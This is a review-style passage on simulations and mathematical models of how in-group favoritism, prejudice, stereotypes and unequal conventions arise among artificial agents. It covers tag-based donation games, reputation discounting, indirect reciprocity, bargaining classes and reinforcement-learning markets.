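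With b = 8, the ratio is 0.78 when w is 0.2 and 1.36 when w is 0.5. Even for very large b, discrimination is favored whenever w exceeds ln(2)/2, about 0.35. The threshold on the two-dimensional grid is considerably lower, but raising the benefit also doesn't restore full cooperation there once w is high enough.

Which color agents favor depends on the colors' relative numbers. In the main simulations, the share of greens rises steadily from zero at one end of the grid to 100% at the other. With b above 4, agents in each region favor the local majority and make about three quarters of all possible gifts. With b slightly below 4, they favor the local minority and make only a quarter of possible gifts.

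### Up to seven colors

Jensen, Tischel and Bornholdt (2019), in *Discrimination emerging through spontaneous symmetry breaking in a spatial prisoner’s dilemma model*, extend the simulation to as many as seven colors, now scattered at random in equal proportions. A strategy states for each color whether to give, so three colors allow 8 strategies and seven allow 128. They varied b up to 10 and w from 0.01 to about 1. With three colors, typical runs ended as follows:

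| Benefit b | Selection pressure w | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | Almost nobody gives |
| 3 | 0.1 | Almost everyone gives to one color |
| 8 | 0.1 | Almost everyone gives to the same two colors |
| 8 | 0.06 | Almost everyone gives to all colors |
| 8 | 1 | A patchwork of rules that favor one or two colors |

In the run with b = 3, three rules spread at first, each favoring a different color. Once these rules had displaced all the universal defectors, one drove out the other two. The colors were interchangeable, so which one the population came to favor was a matter of chance. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The result meets most of the conditions for spontaneous bias, but the designers supplied the discriminating rules and mutation introduced them into the population.

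The number of colors had almost no effect on the selection pressure at which discrimination began, even though the only two strategies that treat all colors alike make up a quarter of the options with three colors and less than 2% with seven. The number of neighbors mattered more. When Jensen and colleagues raised it from 4 to 12 and increased the benefit in proportion, agents began to discriminate at a lower selection pressure. With ten or more neighbors and w = 1, almost everyone gave to a single color.

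In the model by McAvity and colleagues, agents also had a separate response to each color and came to help only their own, but a successful neighbor passed on its color along with its behavior. The two models differ in other details, but Jensen and Bornholdt also attribute the hierarchies in their model to colors staying fixed. Whether copying produces in-group favoritism or a hierarchy therefore seems to depend largely on whether agents copy color along with behavior.

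### Copying a rule about "my own group"

Agents may also copy a rule such as "help your own group", which leads the copier to help different agents if it belongs to another group. Hales and Edmonds test rules of this kind without a grid. Each of their 1,000 agents has a permanent tag, which stands for one of two ethnicities, and a second tag that others can copy, like a style of dress. Agents also differ in how they define their in-group, which can be those with the same permanent tag, those with the same copyable tag, those who match on both, or everyone. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and, if the other has done better, copies everything except the permanent tag.

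Agents gave in 92% of their games, but almost none of them defined their in-group by the permanent tag alone. On average, about 80% used only the copyable tag and 20% required both tags to match. About 40% of gifts went to a different ethnic group, compared with the 50% expected if agents ignored ethnicity. These figures varied widely. In some runs, agents that required both tags took over for long periods, and gifts between ethnic groups almost stopped.

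Such periods begin by accident. A new group starts when one agent acquires an unused copyable tag. If its first few recruits share its permanent tag, the group loses nothing by requiring a match on both tags. The group prospers and attracts imitators of both ethnicities, who copy this requirement along with its other traits. The group is then ethnically mixed, but its members give only to those of their own ethnicity. Early groups are less likely to be uniform when there are more ethnicities. With four ethnicities, gifts between ethnic groups were only 4% below the expected level, and with eight, about 2%.

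Two assumptions help produce this result. Agents play with their in-group whenever it has another member, and the copyable tag mutates ten times as often as the other traits. The simulation still shows that bias based on a permanent tag can spread by imitation if it is attached to a tag that agents can copy.

Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags*, also place agents on a grid. Their agents copy a more successful neighbor with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Arrivals carry the tag "new", which changes to "approved" if they survive for a set time. Under this copying rule, the ethnocentric strategy dominates only when giving reduces the giver's payoff slightly and approval is quick. When tags are fixed and only the four standard strategies are available, cooperation abruptly gives way to universal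 defection once the giver's loss exceeds a critical value.

Cooperation survived at higher costs after Jeong and colleagues added two more strategies, one of which is to give only to approved agents. They call this strategy egalitarian because it treats natives and approved immigrants alike. But a new agent that follows it gives to approved agents and refuses other newcomers, much like the green agents that give only to blues. Unlike the green agents, newcomers who live long enough join the favored group.

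### Mixing, movement and noisy tags

Hammond and Axelrod's result depends on agents staying close to their relatives. When agents in their model meet partners at random, four times per cycle, 86% are universal defectors and 10% are ethnocentric. With two colors instead of four, ethnocentric agents (4.8%) are no more common than traitors (5.1%). Letting children settle anywhere on the grid has a similar effect to random meetings, because it separates families even though each agent still has fixed neighbors.

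Larger neighborhoods weaken the result more gradually. The share of ethnocentric agents peaks at 77% with six neighbors, and with sixteen they are only as common as universal defectors. Jensen and colleagues found the opposite for hierarchies, which form more easily when agents have more neighbors. Connecting everyone in a learning population may therefore prevent family-based favoritism and still allow agents to agree on a favored color.

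A few long-distance links do little to weaken ethnocentrism. When the agents stand on a ring and 5% of their links lead to random others, the ethnocentric strategy can remain the most common with up to twenty neighbors per agent. When all links are random, the limit is four neighbors.

Noise in the tags changes which strategy does best only when there is a lot of it. At the original mutation rate of 0.5%, ethnocentric agents rarely refuse to help their own relatives. If children change color at birth more than 30% of the time, ethnocentric agents refuse too many relatives, and universal cooperators overtake them. The same happens if ethnocentric agents mistake a member of their own color for an outsider half the time.

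### Partnerships across groups

Mouri and Shultz change reproduction so that a child needs two neighboring parents, at least one of which must be willing to cooperate with the other. The child inherits two traits, how it treats its own group and how it treats outsiders, each from a parent chosen separately at random. Refusing to cooperate with outsiders now directly limits reproduction, since two ethnocentric neighbors of different colors cannot have children together.

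When the cost of giving was less than 0.4 times the benefit, universal cooperation became the most common strategy. Above that level, ethnocentrism was again the most common. In three control experiments, each of which removed one element, agents either cloned themselves, paired only within their group, or paired with a random neighbor regardless of cooperation. Universal cooperation did not dominate in any of these versions at any cost of giving, so mixing the groups was not enough, and agents also had to gain something from cooperating with other groups that they could not get otherwise.

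The results also depended on how mixed children were classified. If they belonged to one parent's group, or formed a new group with others of the same ancestry, universal cooperators won when the cost of cooperating was low. If they counted as members of both parents' groups, the ethnocentric strategy dominated at all but the highest costs. But the borders between groups then nearly vanished, so ethnocentric agents had few outsiders to refuse.

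### Empty sites

Permanent gaps in the grid can also weaken favoritism among agents that imitate. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, keep the number of empty sites constant and vary whether they are scattered or clumped together. The agents choose among the same four strategies as Hammond and Axelrod's. An agent compares its payoff with that of a random partner and adopts the partner's strategy with probability

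1 / (1 + e^(−β(partner's payoff − own payoff)))

where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half.

Ethnocentric agents became much rarer, and universal cooperators dominated, when there were many tags, cooperation required little sacrifice, and the empty sites were scattered or only moderately clumped. This held for many starting conditions, including some that initially favored other strategies.

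Zhang and colleagues, however, use the Snowdrift game, which is more favorable to cooperation than the donation game. Two players share a job that costs c and brings each of them b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 2.5 if both work. If only one works, it earns 2 and the other earns 3. If neither works, both earn nothing. Working is therefore the better reply to a partner that refuses, whereas in the donation game refusing is always better. Two ethnocentric agents with different tags both refuse and get nothing, which happens more often when there are more tags. These mutual refusals probably explain part of the effect of having many tags, and they make the result a weak guide to situations in which helping a refuser is a pure loss. Earlier simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, of which the donation game is a special case, also found that a moderate number of empty sites can promote indiscriminate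 cooperation, but their agents had no tags.

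## Prejudice that spreads by copying successful agents

In most of the simulations so far, agents choose whom to help by tag or position and have no information about how a partner has treated others. Agents with reputations can also use indirect reciprocity, which means helping those with a good reputation in the expectation that third parties will help in return. This could weaken group bias, because a generous outsider can earn a good reputation. Whitaker and colleagues let agents discount an outsider's good reputation, and the size of the discount spread by payoff-biased copying.

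### Two reputations and a discount

The population has 100 agents. In most runs, it is divided into five sub-populations of 20, each with its own trait, which agents can neither change nor copy. An agent's prejudice level, α, is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Its in-group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its prejudice level, so two agents with the same trait but different prejudice levels are outsiders to each other.

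Every agent has two reputations, which are whole numbers from −5 to 5 and return to zero at the start of each generation. Its universal reputation ignores groups. Its in-group reputation is its standing with its own group, which accepts prejudice as an excuse for refusing outsiders. Each generation has four parts:

1. **Play.** The program picks a random donor 5,000 times, so each agent gets about 50 turns. With probability S the donor meets a member of its in-group, and otherwise it meets an outsider.
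2. **Comparison.** The donor compares its own in-group reputation with the recipient's. If the recipient is an outsider, the donor uses the recipient's universal reputation multiplied by (1 − α). Three yes-or-no settings determine whether it gives to recipients that rank below it, level with it or above it.
3. **Judgment.** Giving raises both of the donor's reputations by 1. Refusing lowers them by 1, unless the recipient ranked below the donor. The universal reputation depends on a comparison without any discount, while the in-group reputation allows for the donor's prejudice.
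4. **Copying.** Each agent has a 10% chance of copying another agent's settings, including α. With probability P it copies from its in-group, and otherwise from the whole population. In both cases it favors high earners. Each copied setting has a 1% chance of mutating.

S therefore measures in-group play and P measures in-group copying. One passage in the paper describes a high P as learning from outsiders, which contradicts the paper's definition of P. An agent that gives loses 0.7 times what the recipient gains. Whitaker and colleagues deliberately chose this fairly high loss, and note that a lower one would reduce prejudice because agents would save less by refusing outsiders.

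### One decision

The rule that came to dominate among cooperating agents was to give to anyone with a reputation at least as high as the donor's own. Suppose a donor following this rule scores 2 on both reputations and meets an outsider with a universal reputation of 3.

| Donor's α | Recipient counts as | Donor | In-group reputation afterwards | Universal reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
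| 0 | 3 | Gives | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | Gives | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Refuses | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Refuses | 2 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, the donor keeps the payoff it would have lost by giving, and its group does not blame it. But its universal reputation falls, so outsiders become less likely to help it. Prejudice therefore benefits an agent more when it depends less on outsiders.

Slight prejudice (a small α) can have the same effect as total prejudice. Once a donor's in-group reputation reaches 5, even α = 0.25 makes the donor refuse every outsider, because the best possible outsider's reputation counts as only 3.75.

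The discount can even help outsiders with bad reputations. At α = 0.5, an outsider with a reputation of −4 counts as −2. An unprejudiced donor at −3 would refuse this outsider, but a donor at −3 who applies the discount gives to it. Multiplying by (1 − α) pulls all outsiders' reputations toward zero, and at α = 1 they all count as zero. So α partly measures how far an agent ignores differences between outsiders. In a cooperative population, where most reputations are positive, the discount usually hurts outsiders.

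### When prejudice rises and falls

Whitaker and colleagues first let all the settings evolve, including S and P, for 100,000 generations. Every agent started with α = 0. Within 10,000 generations, prejudice was widespread, and agents mostly played with and copied members of their own groups. Cooperation also rose, but agents cooperated mainly with their in-groups.

A lone prejudiced mutant has no in-group to help it. But if a few agents happen to reach the same prejudice level, they can build good reputations with one another while saving what they would have given to outsiders. Unprejudiced agents keep giving to these prejudiced agents and get little back. In runs with a lot of in-group play, the unprejudiced groups eventually stopped cooperating even among themselves.

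The researchers then fixed S and P to see how each affected the result. Prejudice took hold when S was 0.8 and when it was 0.4. When S was below 0.2, agents depended so heavily on outsiders that they gained more from a good universal reputation than they saved by refusing them. With S at 0.1, unprejudiced groups did better and cooperated more, even when 90% of copying took place within groups.

More copying from the whole population reduced average prejudice at every level of in-group play but made the results less consistent. When S was at least 0.2, the standard deviation of prejudice was 0.3 to 0.4 with P at 0.3 or 0.5, compared with 0.07 to 0.18 with P at 0.9.

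Populations could reach the same overall cooperation level, about 0.7, with very different amounts of prejudice:

| In-group play (S) | In-group copying (P) | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Unequal group sizes made prejudice more likely. In runs with only two traits and S and P both at 0.5, a 90/10 split produced much more prejudice than an even split. Prejudice spread quickly in the minority and then reached the majority through population-wide copying. *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2014) had already found that intolerance takes hold more easily in minorities.

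Prejudice was hard to reverse. When all agents began at α = 1 and P was 0.5, average prejudice fell as the number of traits increased, but only when S was as low as 0.1. More traits help because unprejudiced agents need partners outside their own group. If everyone has the same trait, all the unprejudiced agents form a single group, and every outsider they meet is prejudiced. With two traits, there can be two unprejudiced groups that help each other.

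### What copying contributes

Under the published rules, all members of an in-group have the same prejudice level, α, so copying within the group helps to preserve prejudice but cannot spread it. An agent can acquire a new level only through mutation or by copying from the whole population.

This makes it puzzling that Whitaker and colleagues attribute the 90/10 result to in-group copying, reasoning that one successful prejudiced agent makes up a larger share of a small group. That explanation would work if agents copied anyone with the same trait, but not if they copied only those who also had the same α.

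Mutation could also account for much of the rise from zero. Suppose a mutation is equally likely to produce any of the five prejudice levels, and payoffs don't affect copying. An agent copies once every ten generations on average, and 1% of copies mutate α, so α mutates about once every 1,000 generations along any line of copying. After several thousand generations, the expected average prejudice would be close to 0.5, whatever the starting level. Under these assumptions, an average of 0.3 to 0.4 would mean payoffs were holding prejudice down, and only the range of 0.6 to 0.7 would show that they favored it.

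A run with random copying would have measured this baseline, but Whitaker and colleagues do not report one. Their comparisons between conditions are better evidence because the mutation rate was the same throughout. Prejudice stayed near zero when agents depended on outsiders and rose well above zero when they did not, so payoffs clearly influenced which levels of prejudice spread.

### Did the machines become prejudiced on their own?

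Cardiff University announced that the work demonstrated "the possibility of AI evolving prejudicial groups on their own". The World Economic Forum's *How AI can develop its own biases* (2018) said that AI could now develop prejudice without help from programmers, though it acknowledged that this form of prejudice was limited to the simulation. Fox News, in *Study: How robots can become 'racist and sexist'*, went further and reported simulations on "robot brains".

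Each agent in the simulation was a list of six settings: the three yes-or-no rules for giving, plus α, S and P. The simulation did not include robots, races or sexes. If S and P are fixed, only 40 strategies are possible, and 32 of them have α above zero. None has a negative α, so mutation in an unprejudiced population can introduce prejudice but not a preference for outsiders. The designers also decided that a group would excuse its members for refusing outsiders whose discounted reputation was low enough.

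The claim is still partly right, because the main runs met most of the conditions for spontaneous bias and nobody decided in advance which prejudice level would prevail. But the agents did not invent the discount, and mutation supplied the starting bias. The group marks were also not entirely arbitrary, because the prejudice level that helped define a group directly affected how its members behaved.

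*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) models agents whose group is marked only by their prejudice. They play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A spiteful agent offers 0.1 of the sum and demands at least 0.5 when responding. If it is also prejudiced, it raises its offer and lowers its demand by an amount e when it meets another prejudiced agent. Here too, the designers wrote the favoritism into the strategies. Two such agents can agree only if 0.1 + e is at least 0.5 − e, so e must be at least 0.2. At that threshold, the share of spiteful agents jumps and spite becomes the dominant behavior.

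In the Cardiff announcement, Whitaker was more cautious than the headlines, saying that machines able "to identify with discrimination and copy others" could in future be susceptible to prejudice. Whitaker gave vehicles and internet-connected devices as examples of systems that other devices influence. For prejudice to spread among such devices by this mechanism, they would need shared reputations, a way to copy the settings of more successful devices, and a setting that discounts outsiders.

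Evidence from reinforcement learners would be stronger. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) combines reputation, group identity and reinforcement learning, and describes this combination as under-explored.

### Double standards

Whitaker and colleagues assumed that a group would excuse its members for refusing outsiders. Mathematical models can show when such a double standard would last. They use a simpler kind of reputation, either good or bad, and differ in how observers judge a donor. Three common rules are:

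| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) assumes that agents know the individual reputations of their own group's members but judge all members of another group by one shared reputation. A group can use one rule to judge how its members treat each other and a different rule to judge how they treat outsiders. Outsiders use a third rule to judge the group as a whole.

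Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of these rules with the possible ways of giving. In 588 of them, agents earned a positive payoff and no single agent could do better by behaving differently. All 588 required

b × r > c

where r is the share of meetings that take place within groups. At the cost-benefit ratio used by Whitaker and colleagues, r would have to exceed 0.7.

The combinations in which agents always help their own group fall into three types. The payoffs below are averages per meeting over the donor and recipient roles, up to a common factor, with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5.

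| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Payoff formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | b − c | 2 |
| Partial favoritism | Half the time | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.5 |
| Perfect favoritism | Never | (b − c)r | 1 |

Perfect favoritism can therefore be stable even though everyone would earn twice as much under full cooperation. It is stable only if a group judges its members' treatment of insiders and outsiders by different rules. The group must approve when members refuse to cooperate with outsiders, even if refusing an insider with the same reputation would give them a bad reputation. If all three rules must be identical, only full cooperation remains stable, under either simple standing or stern judging.

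Masuda starts with populations in which everyone already behaves the same way and checks whether an agent would gain by deviating. This approach can explain why favoritism persists but, as Masuda acknowledges, not how it emerges or which stable outcome is most likely.

People seem to use a much milder double standard than one that approves of refusing good outsiders. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) used the Klee and Kandinsky task to divide 604 participants in Japan into groups, then asked them to rate donors from 0 to 100. Participants considered the recipient's reputation when judging dealings within either group. But when a donor had given, the recipient's reputation affected the rating more if the donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group.

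### Favoritism from separate sources of information

Favoritism can also arise when everyone uses the same standard. In the model from *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012), donors ignore group membership and help anyone with a good reputation. Each group has its own observer, who reports reputations only to that group and occasionally makes a mistake.

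Suppose a donor helps a recipient whom its own group considers good. Under stern judging, the donor's group now considers the donor good too. If another group's observer has mistakenly recorded the recipient as bad, that group will consider the donor bad for helping. The two groups now disagree about the donor as well as the recipient. Such disagreements accumulate until each group's opinion of an outsider is no better than chance.

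With a 1% error rate and half of all meetings between members of the same group, agents help insiders about 99% of the time under both stern judging and simple standing. They help outsiders 50% of the time under stern judging and about 97% under simple standing. Outsiders get more help under simple standing because helping anyone counts as good, so groups disagree about a donor only when the donor refuses to help someone.

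These agents do not need to copy one another, since they all follow the same strategy from the start. Small errors create the disagreements, and the lack of shared information between groups maintains them. Unlike in the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, more in-group play slightly reduces favoritism under simple standing and makes almost no difference under stern judging.

Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, found the same kind of favoritism in a model where agents could imitate anyone in the population. It appeared when each group shared its own set of reputations, but not when the whole population shared one set or when each agent kept private opinions. No strategy in the model treated insiders and outsiders differently. The favoritism appeared even when everyone followed the same reputation-based strategy, so imitation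 was not its cause.

Imitation can still affect how much agents rely on stereotypes. In this model, an agent forms a stereotype by judging one random member of a group and applying that judgment to everyone in it, which spares it the effort of finding out about individuals. When all reputations are public and observers use stern judging, stereotyping dies out. When groups keep their information separate, a population that already stereotypes a lot can come to rely on stereotypes entirely. Stereotyping can spread even if it reduces cooperation and makes it easier for defectors to take over.

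*Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (Stewart and Raihani, 2023) describes a related model in which stereotypes of large groups tend to be negative. Even when stereotypes are broadly positive, agents often underestimate how willing the other group is to cooperate.

Agents can stereotype others by strategy rather than by predefined group. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) model rare newcomers that judge a partner by the average reputation of the prevailing strategy. As newcomers rely more on this average, the number of stable combinations of judging rule and cooperative strategy rises from 25 to 60. Stereotyping can therefore make more forms of cooperation stable, although this model has no rival groups.

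### Groups that form without tags

Agents can also divide into groups when they have no tags at all. In the simulation by Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, every pair of agents has a closeness score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random pair of agents, who meet with a probability equal to their closeness.
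2. Each of them cooperates with that same probability. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and lose 1 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other gains 3.
3. Mutual cooperation brings the pair closer and mutual defection drives them apart. If only one cooperates, their closeness does not change.
4. After mutual cooperation, they compare how close each is to every other agent. The one with the weaker opinion of a third agent moves toward the other's view.

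The division starts by chance. When a pair with a closeness of 0.5 meets, there is a 25% chance that both agents cooperate and a 25% chance that both defect. In a typical setting, one meeting with mutual cooperation raises their closeness to 0.83, and one with mutual defection lowers it to 0.17, which is two thirds of the way to 1 or 0. The closer pair is then five times as likely as the more distant pair to meet when drawn, and both its agents cooperate in 69% of their meetings, compared with 3% for the more distant pair.

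The fourth step turns these relationships into groups through a form of conformity. Suppose one agent has a closeness of 0.62 to a third agent, while its partner has a closeness of 0.10 to that agent. The partner's opinion is stronger because it is further from 0.5, so the first agent's closeness drops, for example by half to 0.31.

With 50 agents, distinct groups formed in every simulation that included both reciprocity and the sharing of opinions. Agents earned an average payoff of 0 with neither, 0.24 with reciprocity alone, and 0.47 with both. Reciprocity alone produced cooperating pairs, and copying friends' opinions joined them into larger groups. Identical settings could lead to one large group, several smaller ones or mostly isolated agents. Making agents much more trusting produced a single group, while making them very suspicious prevented groups from forming.

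Payoffs did not affect these agents' behavior, so a successful exploiter could not attract imitators. An agent's group consists of those it has come to cooperate with, so favoritism is part of what makes them a group. Minimal groups, by contrast, exist before the favoritism.

In *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012) produced groups without tags or copying. All their agents see every donation, but each has its own opinion of the others. Each opinion starts as good with probability p and bad otherwise. Under stern judging, two agents will agree about a donor if they agree about the recipient and disagree otherwise, whatever the donor does. Over many rounds, these agreements and disagreements extend to everyone, until the population splits into two groups that help only their own members.

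The groups contain shares p and 1 − p of the population. Of the 16 judging rules that Oishi and colleagues compared, only stern judging produced this split. Helping those with a good reputation then remains stable if

b/c > ½ [1/(2p − 1)² + 1]

If p is 0.8, the benefit must be at least 1.9 times the cost, and if p is 0.6, more than 13 times. At a cost-benefit ratio of 0.7, the larger group would need about 87% of the population. When the groups are almost equal, universal defectors do well because an agent that offends one group still has a good reputation with the other, which is large enough to support it.

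A small change to the judging rule allows more than two groups. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2025) studies a rule called judging, which differs from stern judging in one case. An observer that already considers a donor bad does not think better of it for refusing to help a bad recipient. Two agents with a common enemy can therefore remain enemies, and the population can divide into any number of hostile groups.

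Occasional errors make members leave, join or change groups. If an agent in a group of ten mistakenly decides that a fellow member is bad, it has a one in ten chance of ending up alone. The chance is one in a hundred in a group of 100, so large groups lose members less easily through such errors. Over time, one very large group emerges alongside many small ones. About 30% of all opinions are good, compared with 50% under stern judging.

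Bae and colleagues point out that the same pattern of friendships and hostilities would arise if people chose among several clothing colors and befriended only those wearing the same color. An observer who sees only the resulting groups cannot tell whether a shared judging rule or a preference for similar agents produced them, and would have to follow how members join and leave to find out.

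## Conventions attached to groups and passed to newcomers

In the donation game, helpers give up some of their own payoff, so a group of them always has to cope with cheats. Many other interactions don't have this problem. For example, two programs that exchange data need the same format, but it hardly matters which one. A convention is a behavior that each agent follows because others do, though an alternative would have worked as well. If red agents happen to settle on one convention and blue agents on another, color starts to predict how a partner will behave. Agents can then gain by choosing partners of their own color, even though color itself still has no effect.

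### When it pays to prefer one's own tag

In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003) use this idea to explain why ethnic groups have distinctive dress and speech. They doubt that such markers evolved to direct help toward fellow members, because of the green-beard problem. In a coordination game, people gain nothing by displaying a false marker, because it attracts partners who follow the other convention.

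In their game, two agents earn 1 each if they follow different conventions and 1 + δ each if they follow the same one. With δ = 0.5, the agent on the left earns:

| | The other follows A | The other follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows A** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Follows B** | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose that in one population 90% of agents are red and 90% follow A, but reds are no more likely than blues to follow A. In a second population, only 10% are red and 10% follow A, again with no link between the two. If the populations mix completely, half of all agents are red and half follow A. But 82% of the reds now follow A, and 82% of the blues follow B, because most reds came from the population where A was common. The average payoffs for reds are:

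| | Random partner | Red partner |
|---|---|---|
| Red that follows A | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Red that follows B | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Average red | 1.25 | 1.35 |

Agents of either color therefore do better, on average, by preferring partners of their own color. The few reds that follow B do badly with red partners, so other agents seldom copy them, and the link between color and convention becomes stronger.

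This preference is reasonable, but it is still favoritism. A red agent that avoids all blues also avoids the 18% of them who follow A and would have been ideal partners. The agent would have no reason to look at color if it could see conventions directly, but in the model they are hard to see before an interaction.

In the full model, agents copy successful members of their own population, and some agents move between populations in each period. An agent meets a random partner with probability e and otherwise meets one with its own tag. Let p be the share of agents that follow the more common convention, q the share that follow the other, and R the correlation between tag and convention. The common convention then has a payoff advantage of

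δ(p − q)[1 − (1 − e)R²]

With δ = 0.5, a 70/30 split and e = 0.3, the more common convention has an advantage of 0.2 if tags don't predict which convention an agent follows. The advantage falls to 0.074 if R² is 0.9, because followers of the rarer convention then mostly meet one another. Tags can therefore keep a minority convention from disappearing.

In simulations by McElreath and colleagues, 55% of one population and 45% of another initially followed the same convention. The two populations ended up with different conventions and different tags, even though the same tag was more common in both at the start. Random starting conditions led to this result more often with six populations than with two. The result did not occur when too many agents moved between populations, when agents could not find partners with their own tag, or when they often copied a tag from one agent and a convention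 from another. Agents with permanent tags would similarly mix one group's tag with another group's convention whenever they copied a member of another group, so their tags would probably stay linked to conventions only if they copied within their own group.

The simulations start with some preference for one's own tag. McElreath and colleagues argue that selection would then strengthen this preference, so they explain its growth better than its origin. They also expect the mechanism to extend to cooperation. If a group punishes members who refuse to help, helping becomes the safe choice wherever others help, and a tag can come to mark this norm as it can any other convention, whether or not the convention is a good one.

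### Unequal shares from meaningless tags

Agents can also coordinate on a convention that favors one side. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) explains that bargaining models tend to produce fair division when everyone belongs to a single population, but often produce discriminatory norms when they include groups.

An early example is the simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. Two agents each demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Both get what they demanded if the total is at most 100%, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent on the left receives:

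| | The other demands 30 | The other demands 50 | The other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demands 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demands 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demands 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The population has 50 dark and 50 light agents with identical abilities. Each remembers the last 20 demands its opponents made and the color of the opponent who made each one. It usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against remembered opponents of its current partner's color, but 20% of the time it chooses at random.

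Chance can start a division between the colors. Suppose a light agent remembers 20 meetings with dark agents, who demanded 70 in nine of them and 50 in the other eleven. Demanding 50 would earn the light agent 27.5 on average and demanding 30 would earn it 30, so it demands 30. A dark agent that remembers light agents demanding 30 in 15 of 20 meetings, and 50 in the rest, expects 52.5 from demanding 70 and 50 from demanding 50, so it demands 70. Each color's demands then confirm the other's expectations.

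In one run, after 225 periods, agents of each color divided the pie equally among themselves, but dark agents took 70 and left 30 when they met light agents. In another, the dark agents again dominated, and the light agents did not agree on how to share among themselves. Other random starts led to equal division between the colors. Only the dark agents in the unequal runs show in-group favoritism, since they leave 50 to their own color and 30 to the other. Light agents leave more to dark agents than to their own color. Jensen and Bornholdt found this kind of hierarchy among agents that copy rich neighbors, but the agents here respond to their own memories instead of copying others.

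According to the mathematical theory, equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run if agents have long memories, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random demands are rare, but reaching it can take an extremely long time. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to escape from a class system, because escapes were very rare even with only ten agents of each color and a memory of ten demands.

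Chance produces such a system more easily under some learning rules than others. *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018) describes a version in which agents keep a running average of their own profits from each demand instead of a list of their opponents' demands. In this version, the discriminatory norm appears only if the agents' initial preferences lean toward it. Weisbuch therefore calls this the persistence of discrimination rather than the emergence of classes.

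### A stereotype that outlasts its cause

The bargaining simulation keeps the same agents throughout. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2025), Gelpí, Tang and colleagues tested whether a group convention survives when newcomers replace all the original agents. Their agents are reinforcement learners, each with its own neural network.

The agents chop wood, mine stone or build houses, and earn points by building or by selling what they have collected. A specialist in chopping or mining succeeds 75% of the time at its own job and 25% of the time at the other. To sell two units of a resource for one point, an agent needs another learner, the market decider, to guess correctly whether it is bringing wood or stone. The decider gains a point for a completed sale and loses one for a wrong guess. It sees a 16-digit code that identifies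 the agent. The agents see only their own possessions, not their group, so they can learn only how the market treats them.

When the codes had no connection with skill, the decider learned to recognize individuals. It came to guess their skills correctly 95% of the time, though reaching that accuracy took longer in larger populations. Gelpí and colleagues then used three digits of the code as a group label. In a group known for chopping, half the members were choppers, a quarter were miners and a quarter were builders. In a group known for mining, half were miners and a quarter were choppers.

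The decider still had enough information to recognize individuals, but it learned the group pattern first. It began to expect wood from miners in the chopping group, and many of those miners switched to wood. When collecting, they used their own skill about 21 percentage points less often than comparable agents in the first experiment. Their rewards fell, while rewards rose for agents whose skill matched the stereotype.

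A miner might give in if the pressure to conform is strong enough. It needs about 2.7 turns to mine two units of stone and eight turns to chop two units of wood. In a simple calculation that ignores houses and assumes the miner keeps its goods after a failed sale, switching to wood is worthwhile only when the decider expects stone from it less than about 15% of the time. Each miner that switches makes wood a safer guess, which increases the pressure on the rest.

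Gelpí and colleagues next replaced the agents, 20% at a time, with untrained newcomers. Choppers and miners were now equally common in both groups, so the label no longer predicted skill, but the stereotype grew stronger with each replacement. Newcomers whose skill did not match the stereotype came to collect mostly the resource they were bad at collecting. After the fifth replacement, when none of the original agents remained, the researchers also replaced the decider. The new decider learned the same stereotype from agents that had adapted to the old one. Total rewards ended up well below their level before the replacements.

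Small populations weakened the effect. With 100 agents, the decider mostly judged minority members by their own skills, but with 600 it relied almost entirely on the stereotype. Gradual replacement probably mattered too, since each newcomer entered a market where the old expectations were already in place. Replacing all the agents and the decider at once would have roughly recreated the first experiment, in which no stereotype formed.

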